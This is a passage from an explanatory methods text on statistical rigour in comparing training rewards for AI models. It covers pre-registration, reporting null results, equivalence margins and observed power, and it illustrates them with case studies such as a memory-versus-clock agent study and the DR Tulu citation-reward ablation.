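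The first part of *Memory or a Clock?* included three pilot seeds among its 30, although the pilot was the reason for the study. This did little harm, because those three can have raised the average gap of 25 points by no more than about 1 point. The second part used 20 new seeds, excluding the pilot seeds, the 30 earlier ones and three used only for tuning.

### Safeguards

A plan is convincing only if readers can check when it was written. Websites such as OSF and AsPredicted store a time-stamped copy that researchers can keep private until they publish. A commit to a code repository also has a date, but its author can set that date to anything, so a record on a third party's server is better evidence.

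The team should write the analysis script before it has results. It can test the script on runs that all used the same reward function, where the script should find a significant difference in about 5% of comparisons. If there are too few real runs, the team can use simulated scores. Out of 1,000 simulated comparisons with no true difference, about 50 should be significant, and 100 would suggest a mistake. The team can also add a known difference to the data to check whether the script detects it and subtracts the arms in the right order.

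Like the scorers, the analyst should see only coded arm labels until the analysis is final. The codes hide which arm scored higher but not the size of the difference, so the analyst can still see that the arms are close and make choices that bring them closer. To hide the size as well, a colleague can add a secret number to every score in one arm and subtract it at the end.

The seeds for the final runs should come from a rule written into the plan, for example the first 30 numbers from a named random number generator, skipping any the team has used before. Nobody can then replace a disappointing run with one trained on a different seed.

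A single primary outcome needs no correction for multiple tests. If several outcomes could each support the claim, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even when the outcomes are related. With m tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. *Memory or a Clock?* planned three main comparisons and ran two, with p-values of 0.000002 and 0.021. It corrected for all three, which raised the p-values to 0.000006 and about 0.04. Correcting for only the two it ran would have left the larger p-value at 0.021.

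A log of deviations records what changed, when, why, and whether anyone had seen results by then. Where possible, the report gives the result with and without the change. For *Preregistration in practice* (2023), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues planned to include every hypothesis in the psychology studies they examined. They later realised that predictions of "no effect" would make one comparison unfair, so they removed them. They reported the p-value without these predictions (0.96) and with them (0.98), showing that the change made no difference.

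### A plan in practice

The second part of *Memory or a Clock?* compares network architectures, but its plan would also work for comparing rewards. In the first part, agents with a memory found a red ball in a small maze 25 percentage points more often than agents without one. The memory might have helped them remember the maze. It might also have let them count steps, which is useful because each episode ends after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with time.

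Before the new runs, the plan set three comparisons and required each to show a difference of at least 15 points, a corrected p-value below 0.05, and a confidence interval above zero. The final scores came from 64 mazes that no agent had seen. The software opened these mazes only after the analysis was final, recorded a fingerprint of that analysis, and would not open them again for a different one.

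Agents with a memory succeeded in 95.0% of these tests. Agents of the same size with no memory, but with a clock showing the current step, succeeded in 91.7%. The difference of 3.3 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0) was statistically significant but far below the 15-point threshold, so the claim was unsupported under the plan. Without the threshold, the same result could have been reported as evidence that memory significantly improves performance. The plan's other completed comparison met its threshold: erasing the agents' memory at every step lowered their success rate by 28.0 points.

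The study also reports departures from its plan. It never ran the third comparison, which needed a version of the task where the agent sees everything. After 46 of the first 80 runs had been examined, it added agents with a larger network and no clock. After the main result, it added two more kinds of agent with a clock and tested them on mazes the software had already opened. It labels all three additions as exploratory. It also repeated two interrupted runs with the same seeds and kept their partial results.

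Two weaknesses remain. The plan was not posted on a public platform, so readers have to trust its date. The analysis had also been run on an older set of mazes before it was finalized. However, the thresholds were chosen before either set of results came in, and both sets led to the same verdicts.

### Pre-registration in machine learning

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. In *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers of the 2020 workshop complained that the field rewards researchers for beating the best previous score. Researchers therefore leave out negative results, and other groups waste time repeating the same failures. A team that tries a new reward and sees no benefit has little reason to publish, so the published record makes new rewards look better than they are. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration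 in Machine Learning* (2020) collects that workshop's papers, on topics from 3D scans to choosing which data to label.

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their two-part form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students had to be reminded to commit to one approach, and some would probably have tried several and kept the one that scored best. When asked what they would do if the test score were disappointing, three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could make the final score too high. Five saw clear value in the form. The sessions lasted 90 minutes and had no comparison group, so they show how people use such a form but not whether it makes results more accurate.

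### Objections and evidence

Pre-registration restricts only what researchers can present as a planned test. They can still explore freely, provided they label the results as exploratory and test anything important again with new seeds. The clearest finding in *Memory or a Clock?* came from exploration. Giving a clock to a small agent without a memory raised its success from 61.9% to 90.7%. The original plan included no comparison that would have shown this.

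Researchers can write if-then rules for the problems they can predict and record other changes in the log of deviations, which answers the objection that experiments never go as planned. Under the guidelines for Registered Reports, editors can approve small changes, but researchers should consult them before data collection ends.

A harder problem is that a plan can commit researchers to a poor choice. One of Hofman and colleagues' students planned to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan. The student could have run both and reported the better method as a deviation. A badly planned experiment, with three runs per arm, a yes-or-no verdict and a wide margin, would almost always find "no difference", and registering the plan would make that result look rigorous. Someone outside the team should therefore review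 the plan before the runs start and check whether the experiment could detect a planted difference.

The evidence that pre-registration changes results comes mostly from psychology, and it is mixed. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Scheel and colleagues in which 44% of Registered Reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Van den Akker and colleagues also compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar ones that were not pre-registered, leaving out Registered Reports. The share of positive results was 69% with pre-registration and 68% without it.

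Ordinary pre-registration may still have an effect despite these figures. Converted to percentages, the 99% interval around the second comparison runs from about 55% to 79% positive results for pre-registered studies. Pre-registered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and 55% of them included a power calculation, against 23% of the others. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could hide a drop in false positives, although adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

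Registered Reports may differ more because journals accept them before anyone knows the results, which also removes the pressure to publish only successes. The two studies counted positive results differently, and neither randomly assigned researchers to pre-register. Researchers who choose to pre-register may already be more careful.

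## Reporting a null result

When a test finds no significant difference between two rewards (p > 0.05), the runs may have shown that any difference is smaller than the margin, they may have left the question open, or the experiment may have been unable to find a difference at all. Researchers often call any of these results "null" and write that the reward made no difference.

The first row of the table uses Singh and colleagues' low-weight reward for intermediate steps, the second uses the eight runs from the first section, and the third uses an experiment with three runs per arm.

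| Result | Correct sentence | Usual wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence shown | "In 14 pairs of runs with this model and training budget, the step reward changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction." | "The step reward has no effect." |
| Undecided | "Reward A scored 4 points higher (90% interval −0.4 to 8.4). With a margin of 3 points, these runs show neither a difference nor equivalence." | "The two rewards performed comparably (p = 0.13)." |
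| Could not have found anything | "With three runs per arm, our permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, so it could not have detected a difference of any size." | "We found no significant difference." |

"No effect" is wrong even when the equivalence test succeeds, because a true difference of 1 point would fit the same data.

An experiment also can't detect a difference between the rewards if both arms received the same training signal, as happens when GRPO cancels out the penalty for wrong answers. Before reporting a null result, experimenters should check in the training logs that the two rewards gave different advantages to the same answers.

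Unsupported claims of "no effect" are common in economics. Fitzgerald, in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, re-analysed 135 claims of no effect from 81 recent articles in top journals. On average, 36% to 63% of the estimates behind each claim failed even lenient equivalence tests.

### What the report should contain

Here is what a report on the eight runs might include. The details of the margin, controls, failures and settings are invented.

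| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Every run's score | Reward A: 58, 60, 64, 66. Reward B: 55, 57, 59, 61 |
| Difference and interval | 4 points; 90% interval −0.4 to 8.4, 95% interval −1.6 to 9.6 |
| Margin and its reason | 3 points, set before training; a larger loss would cost more than the cheaper reward saves |
| Difference the design could detect | About 7.5 points with 80% power |
| Control runs | Two groups of four runs on reward A differed by 2 points; the evaluation detected a planted loss of 3 points |
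| Failed and excluded runs | One run with reward B crashed and restarted with the same seed; none excluded |
| Settings covered by the claim | One starting model, GRPO, 500 updates, eight learning rates tried per arm, questions from one source |

The individual scores let readers repeat the analysis and see whether one collapsed run is responsible for the gap.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, gives an unusually full account of failures and controls. The study tested whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation, by asking them after real alterations and after sham ones that changed nothing. They could not. To check that the procedure would have noticed this ability, Ferrara trained one model to report such alterations, and it answered correctly in all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials. (This is a very strong signal, so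 it does not show that the procedure would notice a weak one.)

Ferrara also reports that one model lost two-thirds of its altered trials because its reasoning exceeded the length limit, and that another gave no usable answers and was left out of the main results. One of Ferrara's quality checks failed. It compared the largest of many random results with a fixed threshold, so it became harder to pass as the number of random results grew. The paper includes the failed check, an explanation of the mistake and the result of a better test, so readers can disagree with the explanation.

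### Power calculated from the observed difference

After a non-significant result, reviewers sometimes ask for the experiment's power. It is tempting to calculate it by assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. The answer, called observed power, adds nothing to the p-value. If z is the observed difference divided by its standard error, then for a test at the 0.05 level

observed power ≈ Φ(|z| − 1.96),

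where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The p-value also depends only on |z|, so each number determines the other. As *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* points out, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. A p-value of 0.12 gives 34%, 0.20 gives 25% and 0.50 gives 10%.

Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below 50%, however good the experiment was. Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two optimisers found a difference of −0.02 points and established equivalence within 1 point. Its observed power is about 5%, which would wrongly suggest that the experiment was useless.

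The detectable difference of 7.5 points in the table does not have this problem. It comes from the number of runs and their standard deviation, so it would be the same whether the arms had differed by 0 or 10 points. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* questions using even power calculated in advance to interpret results. It gives the example of a kidney cancer trial that planned for a hazard ratio of 0.714, meaning the treatment would cut the rate of disease progression by about 29%. The observed ratio was 0.39, a cut of 61%, so the planned figure was of little use for interpreting the result. The conclusion should be based on the confidence interval, while the detectable difference helps readers judge whether the experiment was worth running.

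### The tightest margin the data support

Instead of choosing a margin and testing whether the data fit inside it, an experimenter can report the smallest margin that would have passed. For a difference D with standard error SE, it is

tightest margin = |D| + t × SE,

where t is the value that cuts off the top 5% of the t-distribution. This is the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero. Fitzgerald describes this interval as the smallest region within which the data can bound the estimate. For the eight runs, the tightest margin is 8.4 points.

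Ferrara took this approach. The outcome was the AUROC (also called the AUC), which here measures how well a model's answers separate real alterations from sham ones, with guessing giving 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007, or 0.07 percentage points better than guessing. The smallest margin that would have passed was 0.11 percentage points at the usual 5% level and 0.15 at the 0.01% level. A margin of 0.10 would have failed, with a p-value of 0.081.

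The advantage of this method is that nobody has to choose a threshold. An author can't make a noisy experiment look conclusive by widening the margin, because the noise makes the reported number larger. Two of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons had differences of 0.02 and 0.40 points, but their tightest margins are 0.80 and 0.52, because the second comparison was more precise. Readers with different needs can use the same figures. Someone who can tolerate a difference of 1 point would accept both comparisons, and someone who can tolerate only 0.6 would accept just the second.

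The method also helps when a margin is hard to justify. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes that researchers may lack a good margin even when they plan well, because the people affected by a decision often disagree about which differences matter.

The disadvantage of reporting the tightest margin is that it doesn't show whether the difference is small enough to ignore. Every experiment with an estimated standard error has a tightest margin, so an author could write that the eight runs "bound the difference below 8.4 points" and make a failed equivalence test sound like a finding. A company that needed a margin of 1 point and got 1.3 could easily persuade itself that 1.3 had been acceptable all along. Ferrara's conclusion is less open to this objection because a bound of 0.15 percentage points is far below any level at which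 the models' answers would be useful for monitoring. Most comparisons of rewards will produce bounds much closer to the differences that people argue about.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that a margin calculated from the data gives decision makers more useful guarantees than a test at a fixed margin. The ordinary 5% guarantee assumes that the experimenter chose the 5% level in advance, and it can fail if they pick whichever level gives the most attractive margin. Koobs and Koning therefore propose a curve of margins, one for each level, that remains valid when someone chooses a point on it afterwards. Their method uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. Guarantees that hold for every level at once generally require wider margins.

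A team with a decision to make should fix its margin in advance and also report the tightest margin, which takes no extra runs. A team without a justified margin can report the tightest margin alone, but it should say that it calculated this margin from the data and should not declare equivalence.

A tight margin also covers only the variation that the analysis includes. Ferrara's 11,216 pairs come from two of the eight models. The main comparison of all eight has only 508 pairs, so the bound of 0.15 percentage points does not apply to the other six individually. The result depends on the scoring rule too. Ferrara dropped pairs with an unreadable answer. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of an alteration changed d′, another measure of discrimination, from 0.004 to −0.122, a shift about 32 times as large as the original estimate. Where several scoring rules are reasonable, the report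 should give the tightest margin under each.

### Rewriting a published claim

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to search the web and write long answers with citations. The main reward came from another language model, which scored each answer against a list of criteria for that question and updated the list during training. A separate citation reward measured whether the cited passages existed and supported the claims. Checking citations required many calls to another model and slowed training dramatically, so the team turned this reward off after 650 steps.

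The test of whether the citation reward mattered used two runs that started from the same checkpoint at step 650 and continued to step 1,300, one with the reward on and the other with it off.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 | 2.0 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 | 0.9 |
| SQAv2 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepResearchBench | 42.1 | 41.4 | −0.7 |
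| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 | 0.6 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the citation reward is not the source of the gains "in this regime" and that the criteria-based reward produced most of the improvement.

The comparison has one run per arm, which is too few to estimate run-to-run variation and therefore to calculate a confidence interval or a tightest margin. The 95% interval for the difference would be −2.2 to 3.4 points if the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, and −13.3 to 14.5 points if it were 5 points, the figure Verma reports for reinforcement learning on language models.

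Evaluation noise alone could explain the gap. Shao and colleagues tested the finished agent with two web browsing tools, and its average scores were 66.0 and 65.5. The paper also reports two different HealthBench scores for the finished agent with the same tool, 52.8 in one table and 54.0 in another.

Both arms had also already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, a problem that more runs would not fix. The experiment tests whether keeping the reward on for another 650 steps helps, and cannot show how much it contributed before that. Citation precision and citation recall are two of the four measures averaged in the SQAv2 score. They rose by 25.2 and 20.0 points during reinforcement learning, accounting for 11.3 of the benchmark's 16.0-point gain. The criteria-based reward may have caused this improvement, but the citation reward is an obvious candidate. In the main run, the team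 turned the citation reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped.

A claim that fits the data would be:

"We continued training from one checkpoint at step 650 in two runs, one with the citation reward and one without it. At step 1,300 they averaged 60.6 and 61.2, respectively. With one run per arm, we can't tell whether keeping the reward helps, hurts or makes no difference. Both runs had used the reward for the first 650 steps, so we did not test its contribution to the earlier gains."

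A conclusive test would have taken a lot of compute. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point and a margin of 1 point, it would have needed 18 runs per arm. The main run used about 27,000 GPU hours for 4,000 steps. At the same rate, 36 runs of 650 steps would use about 158,000 GPU hours, nearly six times as many. Doing only two runs and turning off a slow reward when nothing obviously went wrong was reasonable, but the wording of the conclusion is a problem.

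### Who gains from which answer

Researchers who propose a new reward usually want to find a difference, but a developer may want to find none. If AI ratings cost less than human ratings, a finding of no difference lets the developer save money by switching to them. It can also reassure customers when a company has changed the reward in a product they already use. Researchers can have both motives in the same paper. For example, the case for DR Tulu's criteria-based reward is stronger if that reward makes a difference and the citation reward does not.

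The motive can help readers decide which choices in the previous section's table to check first, but it does not show that a result is wrong. An undecided result should not count in favour of whoever benefits from it.

After an undecided result, experimenters should add runs only under a sequential plan that they wrote before training. Early estimates can move a lot, and anyone who can stop whenever they like can choose between them. In Ferrara's eight-model comparison, one model had a d′ of 0.538 after 68 pairs, 0.370 after 74, and 0.022 in a larger set of 3,646 pairs. Without such a plan, experimenters should report the undecided result and plan a new experiment. With the run-to-run variation in the eight runs and a margin of 3 points, a new experiment would need about 20 fresh runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference is zero.

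Teams should also commit to publishing whatever they find. Suppose 40 teams each test a bonus that does nothing, using a sound test at the 0.05 level. On average, one team will find a significant improvement. If only that team publishes, readers will think the bonus works. A developer can also make a cheaper reward look harmless by testing it on five tasks and publishing only the three on which it did no harm. Undecided results are worth publishing too, because other teams can pool them with their own.

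The team should label any finding it did not plan to test as "exploratory", including findings of no difference. In the DR Tulu comparison, the agent without the citation reward scored 2.0 points higher on HealthBench. This was the largest of four differences and came from one run per arm, so it is not enough to conclude that citation rewards make medical answers worse. It could be a reason to plan a new experiment with HealthBench as the primary outcome.
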